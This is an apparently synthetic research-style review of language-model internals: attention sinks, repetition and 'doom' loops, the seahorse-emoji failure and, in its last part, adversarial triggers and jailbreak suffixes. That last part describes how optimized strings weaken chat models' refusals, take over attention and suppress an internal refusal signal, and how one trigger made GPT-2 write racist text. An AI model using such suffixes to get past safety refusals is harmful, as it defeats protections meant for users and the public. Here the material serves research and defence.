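| Version | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
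| Separate gate for every output entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Gate on the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

A gate can remove the sink only if it can close almost completely, differs between heads and depends on the current position. If the gate is applied to the values instead, the massive activations shrink but much of the sink remains, which is further evidence that the two can exist separately.

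Removing the sink explains only part of the improvement in perplexity. The gate that can't go below 0.5 barely changes the sink but brings almost half the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra non-linear step between two matrix multiplications. Normalising each head's output, with no gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the same idea in a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 4.5%, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 202. Perplexity hardly changed, from 10.1 to 10.0. Gates therefore remove sinks in two quite different models, but whether they improve quality is less certain.

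Gates also made training more stable. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a 48-layer model, its perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. Extra normalisation also prevented most of the increase, giving a perplexity of 7.41 at the higher rate. Extra normalisation shrinks massive activations but leaves sinks in place, so the activations are more likely than the sinks to cause the instability. Qiu and colleagues suggest that massive activations destabilise training through rounding errors, but did not test this.

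A gate does not help until the model learns to close it. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about a million parameters for 1,500 steps. The gate lowered the first token's share of attention only from 31.6% to 26.1%, a drop well within the variation between training runs. The gate stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model.

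Changing the training task had a much larger effect. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated model only on its final answer, rather than on its prediction at every position, the first token's share of attention fell to 4.9%. The model still answered about a third of the questions correctly. This fits the idea that sinks arise because attention heads must produce an output even where they have nothing useful to add.

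#### The other designs

There is less evidence for the added denominator term. OpenAI's model card has no comparison of gpt-oss with and without the term, and no measurements of sinks or massive activations. The closest evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who successfully tested an extra learned key in each head. That key's score could vary with the query, whereas the gpt-oss term is fixed for each head, so the result may not fully apply to gpt-oss.

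Sigmoid weights remove most of the sink, but Li, Jiang and colleagues found that they made a 152-million-parameter model train more slowly and predict worse than softmax did. One reason may be that the output grows with the length of the text. If 1,000 positions all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.5, so the weights total 500 instead of 1 as they would with softmax.

The same study kept softmax and normalised each head's output. This also suppressed the sink and lowered the average validation loss over four runs from 2.781 to 2.742, a drop in perplexity from about 16.1 to 15.5. The method is promising, but there are no results for large models yet.

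#### Longer texts

Removing sinks seems to help when a model has to handle much longer texts than it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without gates on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended both to 128,000 by changing how they encode position. These are their scores on RULER, a set of long-text tasks:

| Text length (tokens) | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000, before the extension | 79.50 | 79.77 |
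| 32,000, after the extension | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000, after the extension | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000, after the extension | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before the context extension, the two models performed about equally, so the sink did little harm within the trained length. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the new position encoding disturbs the sink, which the ungated model depends on. They have no rigorous explanation, and the gate may also help for other reasons.

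### Models that mix two kinds of attention

Many recent models use standard attention in only some of their layers. The others use linear attention, which replaces the growing store of keys and values with a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size. For each new token, the layer updates the matrix and reads from it:

$$S_t=F_tS_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t,\qquad o_t=q_tS_t$$

$F_t$ controls how much of the old content remains. These layers have no softmax, so they do not need a sink to absorb spare attention.

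Massive activations still occur in these hybrid models. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that these activations peak just before each standard attention layer. In one 1.3-billion-parameter model, an outlier appears in layer 11, and its token becomes a sink in layer 12, which uses standard attention. Layer 12 then cancels the outlier. When the researchers trained models with the standard attention layer at a different depth, the peak moved with it.

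The peaks merge when more of the layers use standard attention. In one type of hybrid, the activations between peaks averaged 18% of peak height when one layer in 12 used standard attention, and 78% when one in three did. Twelve public models with up to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5 with gates on their standard layers, show the same general pattern. In the researchers' own training runs, such gates made the peaks much smaller but did not eliminate them.

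Removing the peaks from a trained model greatly reduces its accuracy. Su and colleagues set four values of the first token to zero before each standard layer in six hybrid models. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, with the largest losses on tasks that involve finding information in a text. Setting four random values to zero instead did little harm in the two models where they tried it.

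Keeping the activations high between peaks instead raised average accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3% to 37.1% without further training. These models evidently use their massive activations, so engineers need to design models that don't form them, rather than delete them after training.

### Would removing sinks cure repetition failures?

A long run of one word could derail a model for two different reasons, and removing sinks addresses only one of them.

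The first is that the sink circuit responds to each copy as if it were a first token. A model that never learned this circuit should not fail this way.

The second is that attention makes a long run of identical tokens resemble a single copy, with or without a sink. The convergence theorem by Yona and colleagues depends on how attention averages values, not on sink neurons, and they acknowledge that their patch does not fully remove this weakness. Wang also cites an earlier proof by Barbero and colleagues that hidden states can become indistinguishable when the input is repetitive.

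Blurring alone could derail a model. If the last copy's hidden state matches that of the word on its own, the model will predict whatever usually follows that word at the start of a text, which is rarely another copy. The theorem guarantees this match only for endless runs, so it does not show that blurring causes the failures seen in practice.

The designs above also affect blurring differently. Suppose a text consists only of $n$ copies of a word with value $v$, and every score is 0. In the first layer, the output at the last copy is

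$$\text{softmax: } v,\qquad \text{constant } c=1:\ \frac{n}{n+1}\,v,\qquad \text{gate: } g\odot v$$

The gate $g$ depends only on the current token's hidden state, which is the same for every copy, so a gated layer can't distinguish one copy from a thousand any better than an ordinary layer can. With the added constant, the output is $0.5v$ for one copy and $0.999v$ for a thousand, so a long run no longer gives the same output as a first token. But the outputs for 1,000 and 2,000 copies are still almost identical.

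No published study appears to have tested repeated words on a model without sinks. All five models that Kiya and colleagues used have sinks, and Li, Jiang and colleagues did not try repeated words on their low-sink models. The scanner results for gpt-oss-20b are inconclusive because the model mostly refused to repeat the word.

A direct test needs two models that differ only in the gate, like the pairs Qiu and colleagues trained:

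1. Give both models a short instruction followed by 10 to 5,000 copies of a one-token word. Repeat this with many words, because some never trigger the failure, and with ordinary text of the same length as a control.
2. At the last copy, measure the largest activation and compare the final hidden state with that of the word alone.
3. Let both models continue, and record how often and how soon they drift into other text.

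The ungated model has to fail first, or the comparison says nothing. If it does, the gated model's results would point to different causes:

| Massive activations on the copies | Output | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | keeps repeating the word | the sink circuit causes the failure |
| No | drifts, and the hidden state resembles the word alone | blurring is enough |
| Yes | drifts | the gate did not fully remove the circuit |

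The gated model might also drift, but only after many more copies than the ungated one. That would suggest that both mechanisms contribute, and that removing sinks delays the failure but does not prevent it.

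## Why do models get stuck repeating themselves?

When asked to list the 88 constellations, Google's small model Gemma 4 E2B can get most of the first 47 right, then give "Volans" as number 48 and as every entry after it. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports loops in seven of the model's eight answers to this prompt. The prompt is ordinary and the repetition appears in the output, unlike cases where a long run of one word in the prompt derails a model and its output drifts away from the repetition.

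Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to repetition with *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), which showed that models such as GPT-2 write dull, repetitive text when the software sticks closely to the most probable words. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, note that loops became rarer as models grew and their training data improved. Severe loops returned with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

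### How one repeat leads to the next

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how likely a model is to repeat a sentence after several copies of it. The probability rose with every copy. It rose fastest for sentences that were already likely, such as ordinary ones from Wikipedia and books, and for these it came close to its maximum after a few copies.

A simple recurrence shows why this traps a model. Let $p_k$ be the probability of another copy after $k$ copies, and suppose each copy closes a fixed share $r$ of the remaining gap to certainty:

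$$p_{k+1}=p_k+r\,(1-p_k)$$

With $p_1=0.3$ and $r=0.3$, sampling gives these results:

| Copies so far | Probability of another | Chance that the run gets past this point | The same chance if the probability stays at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 6.4% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 97% | 4.5% | 0.0006% |

Most runs stop early, but about 4% never do. In a real model, the probability of another copy levels off below 1, so a sampled run would end eventually, perhaps after thousands of copies. A greedy run would not end, because after two copies another copy is already more likely than everything else combined, so greedy decoding picks it every time.

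The reinforcement may come from the training data. Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on walks through a graph and made one example in a thousand an endless loop between two points. The resulting model's probability of repeating a loop rose towards 1 as the loop continued. In models trained without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. Web text contains some passages that repeat many times, and a model trained on them would learn that a text with ten copies of a line probably has an eleventh.

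### Which parts of a model do the copying?

One possible cause is the induction head, a type of attention head that Olsson and colleagues described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It finds earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed them. This helps the model repeat a name correctly or follow a pattern in a prompt.

Induction heads could also produce self-reinforcement, because every copy adds another place to copy from. Suppose a head reads 1,000 positions, and each matching position has an attention score of 4 while the rest score 0. One match would get 5% of the attention, ten would get 36% between them, and forty would get 69%. If the same word follows all forty matches, they all raise the probability that the model predicts that word next.

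Feed-forward neurons also respond to repetition. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 texts in which a model had started to repeat itself, and compared each neuron's average activation before and after the first repeat:

$$\Delta_n=\bar a_n^{\,\text{after}}-\bar a_n^{\,\text{before}}$$

Only a small number of neurons had a large difference in activation. In Gemma-2B, the activation of the top four kept rising as the repetition continued. In all the models tested, the last layer contained the most such neurons, with a second cluster in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that strong activation of these neurons makes the model treat copying as its task.

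A neuron can respond to repetition without causing it, so the more important experiments switch neurons off or on. Hiraoka and Inui did both and could change the probability of repeated tokens. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) used the same measure, with windows of 30 tokens on each side of the first repeat. Switching off neurons chosen by their depth in the network reduced repetition while preserving the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

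#### Editing the weights

Lazaridis and colleagues made permanent changes to four Gemma 4 models. They used eight prompts that ask for lists, such as TV episodes, noble gases or US presidents. To find suitable neurons, they took an answer that had fallen into a loop and scored each neuron by its effect on the next token of the loop, $t$:

$$\Delta_n=-\sum_i a_n(i)\,\frac{\partial\log P(t)}{\partial a_n(i)}$$

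Here $a_n(i)$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$. A negative score means that the neuron pushes the model towards the loop.

In Gemma 4 E2B, switching off the three strongest of these neurons in one layer cut the number of loops from 13 to 4 in 128 answers. Reversing the sign of a single neuron's output, so that it pushed the model away from the loop, eliminated all 13. But the researchers had chosen that neuron using the same prompts and random seeds. On new prompts and seeds, the edit only reduced loops from 6 to 4 in 96 answers, preventing five but causing three others.

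The final edits did better on the new prompts. The researchers compared each with five random edits of the same size and type:

| Model | Edit | Loops before, out of 96 | Loops after | Fewer loops than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 | only with reasoning off |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 | yes |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 | only with reasoning on |
| 26B (mixture of experts) | 3 experts | 9 | 6 | no |

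The evidence is strongest for E4B, where editing three of 430,080 neurons made a clear difference. E2B's improvement came with less complete lists, which covered 70% of the correct items instead of 80%. All the loops occurred on reworded versions of earlier prompts. Two new lists, of US states and chemical elements, caused no loops even in the unedited models, so they don't test whether the edits work more widely.

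Many different neurons, rather than a single repetition circuit, seem able to keep a loop going. When the researchers scored the neurons again on other looping answers to the same prompt, only about 10% of the top 100 neurons were the same in E4B and 20% in 31B.

### The seahorse emoji

In September 2025, users noticed that several chatbots gave long, erratic answers when asked for the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. GPT-5 would offer a unicorn or dragon emoji, correct itself, try a shrimp, and keep going. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Claude did little better.

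The researcher Theia Vogel examined the failure on her website, vgel.me, with a method called the logit lens. This applies the model's output table to hidden states from earlier layers, to find out which token the model would predict if it stopped there. An explanation by Brian Huang, quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, describes the mechanism:

1. To write any token, a model has to build a final hidden state close to that token's output embedding.
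2. For a seahorse emoji, it builds roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji". The same recipe works for a fish or a horse.
3. No token or sequence of tokens stands for that combination, so the output layer picks something nearby.

A toy version has three coordinates, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji". After a phrase such as "here it is:", the hidden state might be (1, 1, 2), because an emoji should come next:

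| Candidate | Output embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) | 4, but it doesn't exist |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |

The horse and the fish are tied, so a small change in context can change which one comes out. This may be why the models produce a different animal each time.

The wrong emoji then becomes part of the input. When a text introduces a seahorse emoji but a horse appears instead, a correction is a natural continuation, and the correction leads to another attempt. The text so far indicates only that the last attempt was wrong, not that the emoji doesn't exist. The model has learned a meaning that it has no token to express, whereas most glitch tokens are in the vocabulary but have no meaning the model has learned.

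duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two suggestions from Vogel for why models treat the emoji as real. The first is that the training data includes posts by the many people who wrongly remember a seahorse emoji. The second is that Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has so many other sea animals that a seahorse is a reasonable guess. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

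Artificial Analysis has a stored answer from late 2025 that contains dozens of symbols, several claims of success and a joke about an "infinite loop error", after which the answer continues. Newer models may well handle the question better, because it became famous and the correct answer is now widely available online. That would correct one fact without fixing the mechanism, so asking for another plausible emoji that doesn't exist would be a better test.

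Gemma 4 can also get stuck trying to recall a fact. When Lazaridis and colleagues let the two larger models write 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the edited versions often stopped repeating phrases word for word but kept correcting themselves instead. The 31B model wrote thousands of tokens about the title of one episode of *The Wire*, including remarks such as "I must be hallucinating". The researchers call this doom looping. They think the likely cause is a missing fact, which changing the copying neurons could not supply.

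### Loops in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, a maths contest for high-school students, and sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted an answer as a loop if some sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the rates were:

| Model | Answers with loops |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
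| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Every reasoning model looped less at higher temperatures, and larger models in a family looped less than smaller ones. Harder problems also led to more loops, with OpenThinker3 1.5B looping on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Some ordinary chat models from the same families hardly looped, perhaps because their training text contains less backtracking and restating.

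OpenThinker3 learned from answers that QwQ-32B had written, yet it loops more often than QwQ-32B does. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop just as rarely, so most of OpenThinker3's loops must come from what it failed to learn rather than from loops in its training data.

#### When the next step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which imperfect learning leads to loops. They call one of them risk aversion. Suppose the correct next step is hard to tell apart from $n$ alternatives in total, while going back or restating a fact is easy. If the training text goes back with probability $p$, a model that can't distinguish the $n$ steps does best in training by assigning

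$$P(\text{go back})=p,\qquad P(\text{each forward step})=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, each forward step has a probability of 14%, while going back has a probability of 30%. Greedy decoding therefore always goes back, even though the training text moves forward 70% of the time.

The researchers tested this with a transformer of about 85 million parameters. It had to trace a route from a start point to a fork with five paths, then follow the one that led to a goal. With long paths, greedy decoding kept returning to the start, and the model reached the goal in only 5.5% of attempts, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. Shortening the paths made the right choice easier to learn. The loops then disappeared, and the model was almost always right.

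Temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the five-path example, this gives:

| Temperature | Go back | Correct path | Ten returns in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 0.06% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 35% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A higher temperature breaks the loop, but no temperature can raise the probability of the correct path above one in six, which is the chance of picking it at random from the six options. In a version of the experiment where the training walks included some wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

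On one AIME problem about two-letter words, OpenThinker3 1.5B kept restating that each word consists of a sorted pair of letters and never moved on. When QwQ-32B continued OpenThinker3's text from the point where the final loop began, it made substantial progress, even with greedy decoding.

#### When the same small error returns

The other explanation needs only slight errors in the model's probabilities. In a second set of walks, all five paths at the fork were equally good guesses, and a walk that reached the wrong end went back and tried again. The trained model gave each path close to the correct probability of 20%. But on 80% of return visits to the fork, the most probable path was the same as on the visit before. Greedy decoding therefore kept trying the same path, and found the goal in 44% of attempts.

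The model's second choice also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never picks it. The preference therefore can't come only from copying earlier moves, so this mechanism is partly separate from self-reinforcement. In this case, sampling at positive temperatures raised accuracy to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the answers were as short as a perfect learner's.

OpenThinker3 1.5B did something similar on a problem about divisibility by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. A real model's actions are much harder to separate and count than paths in a graph, so these examples illustrate the two mechanisms but don't show how many loops each one causes.

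#### Reports from commercial models

Loops also occur in the leading commercial models, but the evidence consists mostly of individual bug reports:

- Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum about an "infinite token repetition loop" in ChatGPT 6.
- In *"are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a user of the programming tool Cursor describes about a thousand tokens of "are" in the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor replied that the issue was known.
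- Carlos01 (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*, reports that the model got stuck on the word "Done".
- *Gemini 2.5 Pro enters infinite "\b" repetition loop* (2026) describes a model that wrote backspace characters up to its limit of about 65,000 tokens, all of which the customer had to pay for.

None of these posts shows how often the repetition happens or what causes it. A fault in the software that runs a model could look the same to a user. A loop in Claude Opus 5 is easier to trace because a particular piece of punctuation triggers it.

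### Which remedies treat the cause?

#### Changing how the software picks tokens

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to reduce looping, and most providers of reasoning models recommend a fairly high setting for this reason. It doesn't fix the underlying problem unless the learning errors are small. OpenThinker3 rarely looped at high temperatures, but its answers were still much longer than QwQ-32B's.

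A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, typically by dividing a positive score by a number slightly above 1. It can't distinguish a loop from repetition that the text needs. Suppose "that" has already appeared and scores 12, while "thus" has not and scores 9.5. A penalty of 1.15 lowers "that" to 10.4, which is still the higher score, but a penalty of 1.3 lowers it to 9.2, below "thus". Lazaridis and colleagues saw this substitution in Gemma 4 E4B at a penalty of 1.3, when the model wrote "I cannot help with thus". At the same setting, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the length limit, with invented commands in place of correct ones that the model had already used. A penalty of 1.15 didn't damage the code in this way and reduced repetition in several cases, though not reliably.

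#### Training against loops

Training can address the cause of looping more directly. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, 15.0% of answers looped after the model had learned from example answers. That share fell to 4.3% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 0.4% after reinforcement learning. But Pipis and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had little effect on loops in Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models.

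Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a narrower method called Antidoom. It finds the token that begins a loop and trains the model to prefer sensible alternatives at that position, while leaving its other predictions largely unchanged. In an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, the loop rate on hard maths and programming tasks fell from 10.2% to 1.4%, and test scores improved.

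Lazaridis and colleagues compared this training with their own neuron edits on Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 prompts chosen to provoke loops:

| Version | Loops, Antidoom's detector | Loops, Lazaridis and colleagues' detector | Answers that ended on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 74 | 95 |
| 100 neurons reversed | 104 | 42 | 166 |
| Antidoom training | 0 | 0 | 189 |

Antidoom removed every detected loop, but more than half of the answers still failed to end on their own. Training for longer brought some loops back and sharply reduced six of seven ability scores. The method produced no net improvement on Gemma 4 E4B, for which the researchers could generate only about 2,000 training pairs instead of 20,000.

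The graph experiments by Pipis and colleagues suggest training on better examples instead. When the training walks favoured untried paths, the loops caused by persistent small errors disappeared, even with greedy decoding. The researchers also propose adding short hints to the training text where the smaller model struggles to learn a step. This would address the learning error itself, but they have not tested it on real reasoning models.

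#### Stopping a loop from outside

A loop detector can catch repetition without changing the model. Lazaridis and colleagues used one that flags an answer if it ends with at least three copies of the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens, or contains four consecutive list entries with the same content. Measured against human judgements of 81 answers, it caught 82% of the loops, and 88% of the answers it flagged were loops. A similar rule running during generation could have stopped the 65,000 backspaces after a few dozen.

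Stopping the output when text repeats doesn't fix the cause of the loop. The user still has no answer, and the software has to try again, perhaps at a higher temperature. This method would also miss much of the seahorse failure and many doom loops, where the wording changes with every attempt. A limit on output length catches those too, but it cuts off long answers that were making progress.

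## Why can a string of nonsense steer a model?

Adversarial strings come from an automatic search, and hardly anyone would type one by chance. Some are universal, meaning the same string works on many prompts, including prompts not used in the search.

### The first universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, called such strings triggers. They added them to the inputs of small models, most of them built for a single task:

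| Task | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that one sentence follows from another | one word | accuracy fell from 89.94% to 0.55% |
| Recognising a positive film review | three words | accuracy fell from 86.2% to 29.1% |
| Recognising a negative film review | three words | accuracy fell from 86.6% to 23.6% |
| Answering "who" questions about a paragraph | a short phrase containing a wrong answer | the model gave that answer 48.3% of the time |

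Many triggers also worked on other models. In the first task, the researchers searched for triggers using two models, and the accuracy of a third fell just as far. The "who" trigger transferred less well, succeeding 4% to 22% of the time on three other question-answering models. A six-token trigger made the smallest GPT-2 write explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples, and it worked almost as often on a version three times the size.

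Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that suffixes can also weaken chat models' refusals and carry over to other models.

### Do the strings exploit patterns in the training data?

A trigger may work because it contains a pattern that really does help a model predict its training data, even though people don't notice the pattern. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this case for image classifiers. They treat a feature $f$ as any number computed from an input $x$, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging small change $\delta$:

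$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose a feature averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs. If invisible changes to a picture can shift it by at most 0.3, the average for cats stays at or above 0.2, which still indicates a cat. If they can shift it by 0.8, that average can fall to −0.3, which indicates a dog. A feature that can be flipped this way is useful but not robust, and ordinary training doesn't penalize a model for using it.

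The researchers tested whether such features carry real information:

1. They changed each training picture, for example one of a dog, too slightly for a person to notice but enough for an ordinary classifier to label it a cat.
2. They stored the picture under the wrong label, "cat".
3. They trained a new classifier on these pictures, which all look mislabelled to a person.
4. They tested it on unchanged pictures with correct labels.

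On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, normal training gives 95.3% accuracy. The new classifier reached 63.3% when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7% when every class had its own fixed wrong label. Guessing would give 10%. The 43.7% result is more convincing because a classifier that had learned from the visible shapes would have given each test picture the wrong label assigned to its class.

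The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer, since separate models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered pictures. The original adversarial examples most often fooled the types that learned most from these pictures.

Other researchers dispute how widely the theory applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial examples that use no feature of the data and exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes, so the disagreement is mainly about how much each cause explains.

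#### Evidence from text

The best evidence for this explanation in text comes from the sentence-comparison task. The people who wrote its examples used certain words much more often in sentences that contradict the other sentence. Wallace and colleagues measured this link between a word $w$ and a class $c$ by pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\ln\frac{P(c\mid w)}{P(c)}$$

If a third of all examples are contradictions, but the share rises to 90% among examples containing a certain word, that word's PMI with the contradiction class is ln(0.9/0.333), or about 1. The trigger words were near the top when words were ranked by PMI. The researchers then took three high-ranking words directly from the data instead of searching for triggers. Each word cut one model's accuracy to below 4% on pairs whose second sentence follows from the first.

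Word associations in the training data explain the question-answering triggers less well. Some of the trigger words often appear next to answers, such as "because" for "why" questions, but others never do. Triggers built only from words that ranked high on this association did little better than inserting the wrong answer alone. The models also relied on a crude rule, choosing whatever looked like the right type of answer. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Neither explanation obviously applies to the GPT-2 trigger.

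*FlipJev* (2026) finds a similar effect in a newer model that makes decisions about documents. There is more evidence that particular words push the answer towards "no" than that the model obeys the suffix as an instruction.

### Can a model read nonsense?

Some strings that look meaningless to people carry a meaning that models can use. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for garbled prompts that have the same effect as ordinary ones. They sampled answers $d_1,\dots,d_n$ to an ordinary prompt $p^*$ and measured how much less likely the garbled prompt $p$ made them:

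$$d(p^*,p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ln P(d_i\mid p^*)-\ln P(d_i\mid p)\big]$$

A score of 0 means that the two prompts work equally well. For a request to describe how stars form, the garbled twin scored 4.4, while a readable paraphrase by GPT-4 scored 16.3. A typical answer was therefore about 80 times less likely with the twin than with the original prompt, and 12 million times less likely with the paraphrase. These ratios are so large because small differences at each token multiply over a long answer. The comparison also favours the twin, since the search tuned it for this measure.

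Many of the twins also worked on other models. The researchers found 100 twins using the open model Vicuna, then tested them elsewhere with GPT-4 as the judge. Gemini Pro answered 75 as faithfully as if it had received the original prompt, GPT-4 answered 62, and Claude 3 Haiku 36. However, the search started from readable guesses by GPT-4, and many twins still contain revealing words from the original prompt.

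Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used a stricter control. They garbled short passages so that two models could still translate them back, then asked five other models ordinary questions about them. The control was the original words in random order with some special characters added:

| Passage | Original text | Shuffled words | Garbled version |
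|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple maths problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The passages about invented facts prevented the models from answering from memory. Since the shuffled text also has the original words, the search must have added something useful, perhaps a more helpful order. But most of the meaning still came from those words. Removing an original word usually affected the model's hidden state more than removing a piece of noise, and the results were much worse when the researchers banned the original words from the search.

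In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied 208 ten-token nonsense prompts for Pythia-6.9B, each of which made the model write a particular sentence. They could delete roughly 20% of the tokens without changing the output. Many of the others were fillers that they could replace with unrelated tokens, and some were keywords loosely related to the output. The last token mattered most and could almost never be replaced. It usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the output, whereas most pairs of neighboring tokens within the prompt never occurred in the training data.

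In *Talking Nonsense* (2024), 20-token nonsense prompts shared only about two tokens with the target text, so they were not simply copies of it. They were more ordered than random strings but less so than natural language.

All this shows that some nonsense is readable, but not that every adversarial suffix is. A twin has to preserve the meaning of a request, while a suffix only has to change how the model responds to it. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) connects the two by showing that some suffixes contain meaningful features and that features of harmless text can act as suffixes.

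### What happens inside the model?

Another explanation is that the string takes over the model's attention. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that successful suffixes dominate the information reaching the positions just before the answer, and that suffixes that work on more requests do so more strongly. But according to *Beyond Suffixes* (2026), when the string comes before the request, most layers still attend mainly to the request, even when the attack succeeds.

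*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) examined how a suffix produced by this process affected a small Qwen chat model. The suffix reduced the model's internal refusal signal to about the level seen with harmless requests.

These findings describe how a string takes effect, so they don't compete directly with the other two explanations. A string could attract attention because it contains a pattern from the training data or because the model can read part of it. The evidence supports dataset patterns as the explanation for the one-word triggers, partial readability for the twins, and an effect on attention for many suffixes.

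### How these strings differ from glitch tokens

A glitch token usually causes errors because training barely changed its embedding. An adversarial string can work even if all its tokens are well trained, because the effect comes from their combination. The one-word triggers are an exception, but they are ordinary words that the models had seen many times.

A simplified example shows how ordinary words can add up. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that a review is positive, and each of three words lowers the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.5:

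| Words added | Log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 3 | −2.3 | 9% |

It takes two words together to change the verdict. If the shifts are the same for every review, the string is universal. Real models are less regular, and word order often matters. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words in their question-answering triggers, the average success rate was low, although some new orders worked nearly as well as the original.

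Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They trained a small model on children's stories, using a tokenizer with whole words instead of the usual fragments. The search still found nonsensical prompts that worked like ordinary sentences. But these prompts used rarer words than natural ones, and the researchers suggest that slightly under-trained tokens may help the search. Such prompts therefore differ from glitch tokens in degree. Replacing one bad token with normal pieces repairs many glitch tokens, but it is unlikely to help against a string made of normal tokens.

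### How well do defences work?

#### Filters for improbable text

Nonsense is improbable, so a filter can block prompts with high perplexity. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, this is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

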